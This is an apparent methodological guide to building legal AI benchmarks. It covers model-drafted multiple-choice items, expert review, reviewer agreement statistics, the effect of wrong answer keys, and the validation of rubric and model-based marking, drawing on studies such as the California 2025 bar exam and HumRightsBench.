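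A model can write stems and distractors in seconds, leaving people to check them. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 four-option items on Bangladeshi law made this way, half in Bangla and half in English. The paper tests whether small models use a statute they are given, so each item comes with five sections of one act, including the one that decides the answer. GPT-5.6-Luna, which belongs to none of the tested model families, drafted the items. Two of the researchers checked every question, option, key and cited section and removed 20 items, about 12% if they began with 170.

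After the experiments, two legally trained reviewers rated the remaining items independently.

| Rating | Items, by the graduate | Items, by the master's student |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 120 | 148 |
| Acceptable | 28 | 0 |
| Needs work | 2 | 2 |

These ratings cover the quality of the items, not whether the answer keys are correct. Both reviewers confirmed all 150 keys. Items rated "acceptable" had minor faults of style, such as mixed terminology or uneven option lengths or distractor difficulty. Each reviewer rated two different items "needs work", and all four stayed in the set unchanged. Mahadi and colleagues have not released the ratings item by item, so outsiders can't tell which four they are.

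The reviewers confirmed that each answer key matched its cited section. But a key can match its source even when another rule governs the case, as can happen with the 30-day rule for federal appeals, so someone also has to check that the cited rule applies.

Mahadi and colleagues then tested whether simple rules could answer their items. Choosing the longest option scored 26% and another length-based rule scored 25%, about the same as guessing. Choosing the option that shared the most text with the supplied law scored 37% (56 of 150), which is too far above 25% to be luck. This clue is hard to remove because a correct answer tends to use the statute's words, but writers can weaken it by building distractors from the wording of neighbouring sections. On the 92 items where a distractor shared more text with the law than the correct answer did, supplying the law still raised the scores of five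 of the six models by 12 to 23 points, so text matching doesn't explain that result.

The drafted items look easy, even if their answer keys are correct. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, answered 76.7% of them correctly without being given the law. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all four orders of the options. Under the same conditions, it scored 28.1% on real Bangladesh Bar Council questions machine-translated into English and 9.5% on the Bangla originals. Differences in coverage and the use of machine translation limit the comparison, but a gap this large suggests that the drafting model wrote questions whose answers were easier to guess or to work out from general legal knowledge.

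California's February 2025 bar exam provides evidence from human candidates. About 4,200 people took the exam, for which the state wrote its own multiple-choice questions. When some topics had too few questions, the testing company ACS Ventures drafted more with ChatGPT, and 29 of these appeared on the exam. The other questions came from the test-preparation company Kaplan and from the question bank for California's first-year law exam. The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* reports how candidates answered each ChatGPT question, data that the NCBE does not publish for its own exam. The table combines these figures with those in the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026).

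| Source of questions | On the exam | Performance issues | Negative discrimination | Left unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT drafts | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 9 (8%) | 17 (15%) |
| First-year exam bank | 54 | 8 (15%) | 2 (4%) | 6 (11%) |

Discrimination measures how strongly success on one question correlates with success on the whole exam. Negative discrimination means that weaker candidates did better on the question than stronger ones, which is often a sign of a wrong key or a second defensible answer. The last column is a looser measure because the State Bar had planned to leave 25 questions unscored anyway.

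Twenty-nine questions is a small sample, and nearly half were on criminal law and procedure, so the topic may explain some of the difference. ChatGPT has also improved a great deal since late 2024. But 11 of the 29 had been among the best performers in a trial the previous November, which should have helped their results. After the State Bar removed the six worst, the rest discriminated almost as well as the other questions, averaging 0.18, compared with 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for the first-year bank.

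The published answer frequencies show two more faults in the drafts. The keyed answer was B in 13 of the 29 questions, so a candidate who always chose B would have scored 45% on them. Fewer than 5% of candidates chose each of 33 of the 87 distractors, which makes those distractors about as useful as "90 days" in the appeal item. Mahadi and colleagues found a similar bias toward one position in a separate set of training questions. They instructed the model to spread the governing section evenly over five positions, but it put that section second in 50.4% of cases. Shuffling the positions with a short program is more reliable than instructing the model to vary them.

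Panels of lawyers and law teachers had reviewed all the California questions without knowing who drafted them. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) points out that a single expert also checked all 200 for accuracy, whereas the NCBE uses specialists in each subject. That expert raised doubts about six questions, none of them drafted by ChatGPT. None of the six had negative discrimination, so there were 23 questions in total with either an expert's doubt or negative discrimination.

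A team testing AI systems seldom has enough of them to get such statistics. When a question has no real relation to ability, the standard error of its measured discrimination is roughly 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of test takers. With 4,200 candidates that is about 0.015, so a value of −0.10 is unlikely to be noise, but with ten AI systems it is 0.33, and the same value could easily be noise.

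A small team can still ask a few lawyers from outside the project to answer the items without seeing the keys. If three of them choose the same distractor, the item probably has a problem. The team can also recheck any key when all the strongest systems choose a different answer, as long as it changes the key only when the law requires it. Otherwise the set will drift towards those systems' answers. Some items will fail, so the writers should start with more than they need. California's 23 doubtful questions were 11.5% of its exam, close to the share that Mahadi and colleagues removed. At that rate, a team that wants 120 good items should draft about 140.

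## Having legal experts check the questions

Reviewers now have to find the 20 or so drafts out of 140 that don't belong in the set, so they need to know what faults to look for. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-examined 5,700 questions from the MMLU collection in *Are We Done with MMLU?* and sorted the faults into five types: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options and a wrong answer key.

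Legal items need some further checks. For *TriBench-Ko*, three Korean attorneys separately checked that each item's label was legally correct, that its text included every fact, provision and precedent needed for the answer, that all its authorities belonged to Korean law, and that its false statements were wrong but not trivially so. A team whose items depend on dates should also check the date of the law.

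### Who reviews

Professors, practitioners and students tend to notice different faults. A professor who teaches the subject is probably most likely to know that scholars dispute a point, or that a second option is defensible. A practitioner is more likely to notice that a deadline has changed or that the question would never come up in practice. Law students cost less and can check that a cited provision exists and that the facts are complete.

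A checker's knowledge of the particular area of law may matter more than their job title. For *LegalBench.PT*, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) recruited 22 Portuguese lawyers to answer sets of 50 questions drawn from ten areas of law. Most of the lawyers scored below the leading models of 2024, and some scored below the weakest models. Few lawyers practise in ten areas, so these scores are weak evidence of how a family lawyer would do on family law. They do suggest that a team should have its tax questions checked by a lawyer who knows tax law.

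### Answering the item or rating it

A reviewer can answer a question before seeing the answer key, or read the two together and rate them. Rating is faster, and it can reveal some faults that are hard to find any other way. Canaverde and colleagues had GPT-4o turn 341 law-school exams into 4,723 multiple-choice, true-or-false and matching questions. A practising lawyer on the team read 64 questions that came with a case or other introductory text, and judged that 12 mainly tested reading rather than law. Lawyers who only answered those 12 would probably have got them right, so nobody would have noticed the problem.

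Having reviewers answer before they see the key is better at exposing wrong keys and second defensible answers, because the key can't influence them. In the same project, two lawyers separately answered each of 350 questions. They could use legal texts and the internet, but not colleagues or language models. The two lawyers agreed on 62.4% of the questions, and their shared answer matched the key 88.9% of the time. The keys to recheck first are those for the roughly 24 questions on which both lawyers gave the same answer but the key was different.

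The other 130 or so questions, on which the lawyers disagreed, are harder to interpret. The question may be ambiguous, or one of the lawyers may have been tired. Canaverde and colleagues showed the official answers to two participants who had missed 32 questions out of 100 between them, and received comments on 13. In six cases the participant's answer was also defensible, and in seven the participant had made a mistake. From this the researchers estimate that about 15 of the 100 questions were ambiguous. But with only 13 comments, the 95% interval for the ambiguous share runs from 23% to 71%, which would mean anything from seven to 23 ambiguous questions.

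None of the 13 comments pointed out a wrong answer key, which is odd because the project's other checks suggest that 11 or 12 of every hundred questions have one. That error rate would be enough to explain about a third of the 32 misses. People may be inclined to accept an official answer they have just seen.

It therefore makes sense for the reviewer to answer without the key first and write down one reason, then open the key and the legal authority behind it and rate the item. The reason matters because a reviewer who guesses among four options will match the key a quarter of the time. Doing both takes longer than rating alone. At 30 to 60 minutes per review, two reviewers would need 140 to 280 hours in total for 140 drafts.

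### How far two reviewers agree

With one reviewer per item, a team has no way of telling what that reviewer missed. With two, it can compare their judgements. Suppose two reviewers judge 50 items separately:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| First reviewer fails | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 5 | 50 |

They agree on 44 of the 50 items, or 88%. But two people who each pass 90% of items will agree often even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

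κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each reviewer kept the same pass rate but chose the items at random. Both would pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so p_e is 0.82. Then

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33

The reviewers achieved a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. If each had passed half the items and they had still agreed on 44, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa is low here because nearly all the agreement is on good items, which are easy to agree about. Of the eight items that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only two.

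Those eight items also allow an estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. Each reviewer caught two of the five items that the other failed, or 40%. If every failure is a real fault and the reviewers miss faults independently, together they would catch 64% of the faults (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Eight items would then be 64% of about 12, leaving around four bad items that both reviewers passed. A third reviewer of the same quality would raise the share caught to 78%. These estimates are very rough because they depend on only two shared failures. Kappa is almost as uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.7. Readers can work all of this out if a team publishes the four counts in the table, but not if it publishes only "88% agreement" or only kappa.

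### Settling disagreements

Reviewers should record their judgements before they discuss them. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, a 2026 study of Vietnamese law, followed this order, although its raters were classifying errors in model answers rather than checking questions. Two law students separately classified the errors in each of 480 answers, with a kappa of 0.72, and then settled their differences in a group session led by the lead researcher. If they had talked first, kappa would have measured their agreement after discussion, not their independent agreement. Students may defer to the person leading such a session. Asking a third lawyer to decide from the two written reasons avoids that.

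The team then has to repair the disputed item, drop it or keep it with a label. Dropping it is simplest, but this removes unsettled law from the test along with the bad questions. Repair suits faults such as a missing date. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) describes a larger repair of LawBench, a Chinese test set that used answers from legal consultation websites. The researchers found many flawed reference answers, including wrong conclusions and misread statutes. A language model flagged possible errors and proposed corrections, which legal professionals reviewed line by line. This saves a lot of work, but errors the model didn't flag may have survived. A repaired item is a new item, so somebody who has not seen the old version should answer it.

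When experts disagree about the law itself, it is useful to keep the item and label it as disputed. If six of the 120 items have this label, the team can publish each system's score on all 120 and on the other 114. Readers can then see whether the disputed items affect the result.

### HumRightsBench

Thais and colleagues describe HumRightsBench, a pilot test set on the human right to water. Much more has been published about its reviewers than about those of most sets, and the details show how uneven expert review can be. The team drafted scenarios from UN committees' comments on the treaties, reports by UN experts, leading court decisions and textbooks. In one scenario, residents of an informal settlement in an invented country depend on a few standpipes that often run dry. Sub-scenarios narrow each story to a particular act or failure, such as a government spending its budget on industrial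 projects instead of pipes.

Each sub-scenario has five questions. The first two are about the issue and ask which obligation the state most clearly violated and which type of failure is most present. The third asks which rule applies. The fourth asks the model to rank several rules by relevance, and the fifth asks it to propose up to ten remedies.

Most of the 16 volunteer reviewers came through four technology-policy communities, which probably reach more people who work on AI policy than people who litigate over water.

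The number of scenarios is unclear. The paper's text describes ten: one with six ratings, four with three, two with two and three with none. The tables, including the one in the appendix, list only nine, of which six have ratings and three have none. Nine is the safer figure because the tables contain the actual results.

The paper doesn't state the number of questions either, but judging by the scores, there are almost certainly 40 of each type, or 200 in all. Every GPT-5 and Gemini 3 score for a question type is a multiple of 1/200, which fits 40 questions answered in five runs. Scores for Qwen 3.5-9B, which had four complete runs, fit multiples of 1/160.

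The experts rated the questions from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. The table shows the pass rates beside the models' scores, all in percent.

| Question type | Expert pass rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue: obligation | 72.9 (both issue types) | 52.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 | 39.4 |
| Issue: type of failure | 72.9 (both issue types) | 67.5 | 59.5 | 71.0 | 51.9 |
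| Which rule applies | 91.3 | 71.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 49.4 |
| Ranking rules | 63.3 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Remedies | 85.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 53.1 |
| Overall | | 53.7 ± 1.5 | 50.8 ± 0.9 | 57.7 ± 1.6 | 33.9 ± 2.0 |

Each pass rate is the unweighted average of the rates for six scenarios, so a scenario with two raters counts as much as one with six. For the issue questions, the rate was 100% in two scenarios and 33% in another. Reviewers had pointed out that some sub-scenarios involve several types of failure, and the team responded by asking which type is "most" present. That helps only if experts agree on the type, and Thais and colleagues publish no agreement figure for the questions themselves.

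Thais and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness at identifying issues is a serious concern. The models do score lower on the issue questions than on the rule questions, but the experts also approved a smaller share of the issue questions. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be ones that a human rights lawyer would defend. The ranking questions have the lowest pass rate and are also scored very strictly. With five rules to rank, an answer counts as correct only if at most one of the ten pairs of rules is in the wrong order. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold is very high and are redesigning the questions.

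The plus-or-minus figures show how much a score varied when the same model answered the same questions again. They leave out the considerably larger uncertainty that comes from having only 200 questions on nine scenarios. Qwen's overall score of 33.9% also needs checking, because its five scores in the table average 39.3%. A run with missing answers may have counted in one figure but not the other.

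The paper reports kappa only for the remedy answers. Two raters scored 40 of the models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they covered the reference remedies. When the researchers reduced these scores to good enough or not, kappa was 0.02, so the raters agreed on which answers were good enough about as often as they would by chance. The original scores had a rank correlation of 0.42, though, so the raters put the answers in a loosely similar order.

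The researchers then used these ratings to set the pass mark for an automatic text-similarity measure, which scored all the remedy answers. The measure agreed with the human verdicts at a kappa of 0.54 on the 40 answers used to choose the pass mark. Kappa fell to 0.12 when they tested each answer with a pass mark chosen from the other 39. Expert judgement therefore provides little support for the remedy scores, which make up a fifth of each overall score.

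### Staged review, three raters and a single expert

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that students and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions. A legal assistant checked each question for clarity and relevance, and a specialist checked its legal content. The two then decided as a committee whether to approve it. They dropped 42 questions and edited 971 of the remaining 1,042 at least once.

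The reviewers edited 93% of the questions, which suggests that they took the work seriously. But both committee members had already handled the question before the committee considered it, so nobody new read it at that stage. Three specialists covered all ten areas, and most areas had only one specialist. Nobody independently reviewed the questions a second time, so the project has no figure for how often reviewers agreed, as its researchers acknowledge.

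Some faults became apparent only after 15 models were tested. The researchers looked at the ten multiple-choice questions that were hardest for the models. Two asked about a document that the question didn't include, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested doctrine and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers call only the last flawed, but a reviewer should have caught all five. Because these ten were the hardest of 305 questions, they don't provide an error rate for the whole set. Among the models that missed a question, 87% on average chose the same wrong option. The researchers attribute this to shared misconceptions, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

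*SG-LegalCite* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used more reviewers on a much smaller share of its data. It tests whether a search system can find the precedents a court cited. It has 100,890 records from Singapore judgments, each linking a cited case to the legal principle the court cited it for. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, extracted the principles. Three legal experts then separately rated 131 records from 15 randomly chosen judgments on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.28 for the general legal topic, 3.93 for the specific issue and 3.22 for the principle, which the search task depends on most.

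The average of the three experts' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. For a single expert the figure would be 0.54 / (3 − 2 × 0.54), or about 0.28, so one expert's rating of a record does not reliably predict another's. Lee and colleagues explain that lawyers can often state the principle behind a citation in several defensible ways. That is plausible, but the experts may also have rushed, since each received 100 Singapore dollars for the whole round, or 76 cents per record.

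The experts also rated Claude Sonnet 4's extractions from the same judgments, without knowing which model had produced each one. The principles Claude extracted averaged 3.65. Lee and colleagues kept DeepSeek because it cost a twelfth as much. The ratings measured the quality of the records, but the experts did not correct or remove any of the other 100,000 or so records.

At the other extreme, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, had one legal expert check everything. Their set, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. A program also split 152 generated answers into 968 claims, and the expert judged 838 (86.6%) correct. The expert had detailed guidelines and a pilot phase, but Das and colleagues point out that they could not calculate agreement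 between reviewers because there was only one.

This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that an automatic checker is bad at spotting claims that contradict the law. On the data protection questions, the expert labelled seven claims as contradictions. The checker found one of them, and the published precision implies that it flagged nearly 40 claims. It was probably wrong about most of the others it flagged. Still, a second lawyer could have settled those few dozen disagreements in a day or so, which would have made the finding much more secure.

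For 120 items, having two specialists per area answer the questions separately would be a better use of money than a third stage of review by the same people. A third lawyer would need to see only the items on which the two specialists disagree with each other or with the answer key.

### What checking a sample proves

Teams with thousands of questions usually check a sample. The lawyer on Canaverde and colleagues' team read 33 randomly chosen questions and found four wrong answers, plus five that needed minor changes to terms or wording. Four out of 33 is 12%, but the 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson method) runs from about 5% to 27%. Across all 4,723 questions, that range would mean roughly 230 to 1,290 wrong answers.

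Even that range assumes that the 33 represent the whole set, but they came from only two of its 31 fields, European Union law and civil procedure. The paired answers provide some support from a wider selection of ten fields. Of the roughly 218 answers on which two lawyers agreed, about 24 differed from the key (11%, with an interval of about 8% to 16%). Two lawyers can make the same mistake, so not every difference means the key is wrong, but both checks suggest that the key contains errors.

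A question set can have many wrong answer keys even if a small sample contains none. Suppose a lawyer checks 30 random questions from a large set and finds no errors. If 10% of the keys were wrong, the chance that the sample would contain none of them would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 9% were wrong, it would be about 6%. The result is therefore still consistent with an error rate near 10%. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n questions gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, at 95% confidence. A limit of 5% takes 60 questions without an error, and a limit of 1% takes 300.

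For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), the researchers corrected the test questions by hand but left the training questions as a language model had labelled them. They then inspected 50 random training problems and found one that lacked the information needed to answer it. That is a rate of 2%, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval extends above 10%. Such a rate may be acceptable for training data, and the researchers were right to spend their time on the test questions.

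Checking only a sample of the answer keys makes little sense for a set of 120 questions. If nine keys were wrong, a random sample of 30 would miss all nine about 7% of the time. A team that can afford to have 30 questions checked carefully can probably afford the other 90.

### What wrong keys do to scores

Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 10% of the 100 questions they sampled from MMLU's "professional law" section, compared with an estimated 6.5% across all of MMLU. A common fault in the law questions was the failure to specify that US law applied.

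Gema and colleagues also re-ranked ten leading models of the time on the sound questions alone. In law, Qwen2 rose from tenth place to second and GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Fewer than 90 sound law questions remained, so Qwen2's gain of eight points amounts to about seven questions, and some of the changes in rank may be luck. Models did about as well on the faulty law questions as on the sound ones, or better. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the official answers. Some of the questions may have a simpler explanation. If a question's only fault is that it doesn't mention the US, a model that assumes US law will still choose the official answer.

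Wrong answer keys limit the score of a system that gets the law right. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that always gets the law right will score 90%, and one that scores 95% must be repeating some of the key's mistakes. Canaverde and colleagues report 85.4% for GPT-4o. With 12% of the keys wrong, a lawyer who made no mistakes would score about 88%, so GPT-4o's lost points are a poor measure of how often it was wrong on the law.

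Wrong keys also narrow the gaps between systems. Suppose a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly in law, a share *e* of the keys are wrong, and the system's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. Its recorded score will then be

a(1 − e) + e(1 − a)/3

The last term accounts for mistakes that happen to match a wrong key. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that is right 65% of the time scores 59.7% and one that is right 72.5% of the time scores 66.2%, so the gap between them shrinks from 7.5 points to 6.5.

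In practice, wrong keys don't affect all systems equally. A writer who forgets the exception for federal agencies will make "30 days" the key in the appeal item, and a weak system is likely to make the same mistake. Suppose 12 of the 120 keys in the invented set are wrong in this way. System A chose the wrong key on nine of them and the right answer on three, while System B chose the wrong key on two and the right answer on ten. Correcting the keys lowers A's score from 78 to 72 and raises B's from 87 to 95, so B's lead grows from nine items to 23.

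The distortion can also favour whichever model wrote the questions, because its misreadings end up in the answer key. Canaverde and colleagues tested for this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set of questions in six areas. On GPT-4o's questions, GPT-4o scored 85.8% and Claude 85.7%. On Claude's questions, Claude scored 86.2% and GPT-4o 84.5%. The researchers consider any advantage negligible, and the 1.8-point shift in the gap between the models is small. But the comparison would miss misreadings that both models share, and only a lawyer who checks the answer keys can find those.

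## Having experts mark open answers

Even when the answer key is correct, a multiple-choice item records only a system's conclusion. The item about the mother who became depressed after seeing her son's accident could instead ask, without options, whether her depression is an injury to her health under § 823(1), and why. A system might answer that it is, because she suffered more than parents normally do. The conclusion is correct, but the reason contradicts the stated facts and relies on a rule that the court dropped in 2022. Given four options, the same system might have picked C and earned the point.

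Some small sets drop the options for this reason. An open answer also has no chance floor, since nobody writes a sound page of German law by guessing. The conclusion alone can still be a coin toss when the question is yes or no, so the marking guide should give most of its points to the reasoning:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the depression is an injury to health under § 823(1) | 2 |
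| States that a mental illness can be such an injury | 2 |
| States that the suffering need not exceed what relatives normally feel | 3 |
| Applies these rules to the diagnosis and the other facts | 2 |
| Concludes that it is an injury to her health | 1 |

The faulty reply earns two points for the question and one for the conclusion. Markers might disagree about the two points for mental illness, because the reply treats depression as an injury to health but never states the rule. It would then score three or five out of ten, depending on the marker.

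The marker is therefore a second source of error, on top of the choice of questions, and it can be a large one. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to mark open legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. The two figures are consistent, because averaging *k* markers raises a single marker's reliability *r* to

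kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the reliability of a single marker (*r*) is 0.58, averaging the marks of two markers raises it to 0.73 and averaging three raises it to 0.81, so the first extra marker helps most. In a German study, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale that goes up to 18, where 4 is a pass.

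### Three ways to mark

Experts can mark each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points or levels. They can also choose the better of two answers. Alternatively, a language model can mark the answers, and experts can check a sample of its marks.

| Method | What the result measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | How much of the expected analysis an answer contains | The value of arguments the rubric did not foresee |
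| Choice between two answers | Which answer experts would rather use | Whether either answer is good enough |
| Model as marker | An estimate of the marks experts would give | How it treats answers unlike those in the sample |

Nagl finds that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between model and human markers more than anything else. Choosing between answers can rank them better than marking with a rubric, as it did in one study where attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality. However, this method doesn't provide reasons or a pass mark.

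A rubric helps only on the points it covers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 answers under the official grading regulation. They reached an agreement of 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles several markers and graded scores. On the five answers to the third question, agreement was −0.34, which is worse than chance.

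Three of those five answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but cited only the general rule, leaving out the section with the good-faith exception that decides the case. The regulation doesn't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave 6 to 8. A line in the marking guide would probably have resolved the disagreement. The researchers held no practice round because they wanted to measure the examiner disagreement that affects a benchmark when it relies on a single examiner.

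### One marker for each subject

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) used the 21 compulsory questions from the 2021 to 2023 writing tests, three in each of seven subjects. Three models that are now well out of date (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) answered every question under three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with sample answers, and the question with sample answers and the relevant statutes. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty marked the 189 answers out of 100. Each expert took one subject, so there was no second examiner to compare with.

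The average mark was 25.6, and a candidate fails outright below 25. Ten answers were "good", 17 "adequate" and none "excellent". Claude 3 Opus with the statutes did best, at 37.1. Supplying the statutes cut the share of comments about missing or wrong provisions from 34% with sample answers alone to 17%. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts hardly changed. A law graduate checked every statute and precedent the models mentioned and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 statute references and 66.9% of the 441 precedent references were false.

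Scores across all models and prompts averaged 37 in constitutional law and 9 in civil law. Each subject had only one marker, so it is impossible to tell whether the models were much worse at civil law or the civil-law expert marked more harshly. Comparisons between models within a subject are safer because the same expert marked them all. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure disagreement between markers and warn against comparing the scores with those of real candidates.

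### Three blind reviews and one by the task's author

For each of 15 new exam cases in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) selected three solutions: one written by a person unaided, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers marked each of the 45 solutions without knowing its origin, and the author of the case marked it as well, for a total of 180 reviews. All used the same rubric of ten criteria and 100 points, with 20 points for the correct result.

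The case author knows which problems the facts were meant to raise, so the author's review is a useful reference. It isn't independent, and the researchers left it out of the agreement figures. The intraclass correlation was 0.63 for a single blind reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, as the formula for averaging predicts. The highest and lowest of the three marks still differed by 23.9 points on average. With a pass mark of 50, many solutions could pass or fail depending on the reviewer.

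Agreement was lowest, at 0.46 for a single reviewer, on the solutions people wrote with AI help. Those solutions may have varied less in quality, which lowers this statistic even when reviewers are equally careful.

### Sixteen professors choose between answers

Marking out of 100 assumes that experts can write down what a good answer contains. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues avoided that assumption in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026). They invited all 60 professors who had taught first-year contracts from a particular US casebook in the previous four years, and 16 from 14 law schools took part.

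Each professor submitted eight questions, and the team chose 40: ten about cases or statutes, ten about doctrine, ten about policy and ten hypotheticals. In one hypothetical, someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race and revokes the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Each professor then answered ten questions by other people, without doing research and in no more than about three minutes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, answered all 40. Both were instructed to write about 90 words per answer, the average length of the model answers that the professors had submitted with their questions.

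Finally, the professors compared pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and chose the one in each pair they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag an answer as harmful to learning.

| Result | Models | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contests won against the other group | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| Range of individual win rates | 74.7% to 75.9% | 3.0% to 51.2% |
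| Answers flagged as harmful | 3.5% | 12.1% |

All 16 professors preferred the models' answers overall, and the one who favored them least still chose them in 56% of contests. Gemini won about 60% of its direct contests with NotebookLM, even though only NotebookLM had the casebook.

The 2,918 comparisons measure precisely what these professors thought of these answers. If all of them had been independent comparisons between a professor and a model, the 95% margin on a 75% win rate would be about 1.6 points. Some were between the two models, so fewer than 2,918 count towards that win rate. Salinas and colleagues also treat each comparison as a separate observation when they calculate intervals for win rates. For the harm rates, they resampled whole answers instead, which gave intervals of 2.4% to 4.6% for the models and 9.0% to 15.1% for the professors.

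For drawing conclusions about other contracts questions, the sample size is the 40 questions, because judgments on the same question tend to be similar. Claims about each type of question are based on ten questions. The researchers also report no significant differences between questions with clear answers and other kinds, but only three questions lacked a clear rule or precedent and only two had a false premise.

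The human answers came from 16 professors, whose win rates had a standard deviation of probably around 14 points. On that rough estimate, the average for all similar professors could be about seven points above or below 25%. This margin is several times the one calculated from the number of comparisons alone, but it still leaves the models well ahead. The preference for the models is therefore well supported for short, quick answers in this course, though professors might do much better with an hour per answer and access to a library.

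Salinas and colleagues list further limits. Their volunteers were more likely than those invited to come from the 14 top-ranked law schools (38% against 22%) and to be tenured, and less likely to be women. The study measured which answer professors preferred, not whether students learned more. It also could not show whether the preferred answers were fully satisfactory or only better than the alternative. Longer answers won more often, but length and other surface features did not account for all of the models' lead.

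They also argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, but part of that argument is weak. They compare how often professors agreed about a pair of answers with a minimum they derive from that pair's win rate, and agreement can never fall below this minimum. For example, if four professors split two against two, the minimum is zero, but two of the six possible pairings of professors still agree.

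A fairer baseline is the agreement expected if two professors each picked Gemini 76% of the time regardless of what the answers contained, which is 0.76² + 0.24² = 64%. Actual agreement averaged about 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. This suggests that the professors shared a standard on policy questions but little beyond a preference for the models' answers on the rest. Better evidence of a shared standard is that most professors chose a colleague's answer more often when the other judges also rated that colleague highly.

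### Letting a model do the marking

The professors needed about 45 seconds per comparison, so ranking another nine systems would have taken many more hours. Salinas and colleagues used a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, instead. They first tested it on the 754 pairs of answers that the professors had judged. For each professor, they counted how often that professor and the model matched the majority choice of the other professors. The model did as well as the most typical professor. It then judged 42,652 new pairs, and every AI system ranked above the human average.

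That test could miss a bias towards machine-written text, because a marker that merely favoured such text would still agree with a professor's choice in about three quarters of the comparisons between a human answer and a model's. Reporting the marker's agreement separately for pairs where the professors preferred the human answer would reveal the bias. The test also dropped tied votes, about 14% of pairs, which are probably the hardest to judge. Salinas and colleagues place little weight on the order of closely ranked systems.

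BenGER's main marker, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed less closely with the blind marks on solutions written by models than on those written by people. The headline figures, a correlation of 0.76 with the average blind mark and a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail, come from the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI help. On the 15 model-written solutions, the figures were 0.64 and 0.40. These lower figures are more relevant to the benchmark's purpose, which is to rank models.

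Nagl and colleagues also ran a replacement test, which compares the model with each of the five blind reviewers to see whose marks are closer to those of the other reviewers, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini did well enough against three of the five on human-written solutions and against none on model-written ones. With so few reviewers, the 95% interval for the three-fifths result runs from 15% to 95%.

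The choice of marker changed the pass rates far more than the rankings. Six AI models used as markers ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order, but GPT-5.4-mini passed 62% of the solutions and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88%. Gemini-3.1-Pro marked human-written solutions about 7 points higher than the blind reviewers did, and model-written solutions about 18 points higher. Using it to compare people with models would have favoured the models by about 11 points.

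### Checking a model marker step by step

Suppose the 120 invented questions are open, and Systems A and B each answer all of them. Experts can't mark all 240 answers, so the team wants a model to mark them.

1. Write the marking guide, have lawyers check it, and decide what counts as a pass.
2. Draw 40 questions at random and take both systems' answers, 80 in all.
3. Have two lawyers mark the 80 answers separately, without knowing which system wrote them, and record how far they agree. A third settles the differences. If the lawyers barely agree with each other, improve the guide before testing any model.
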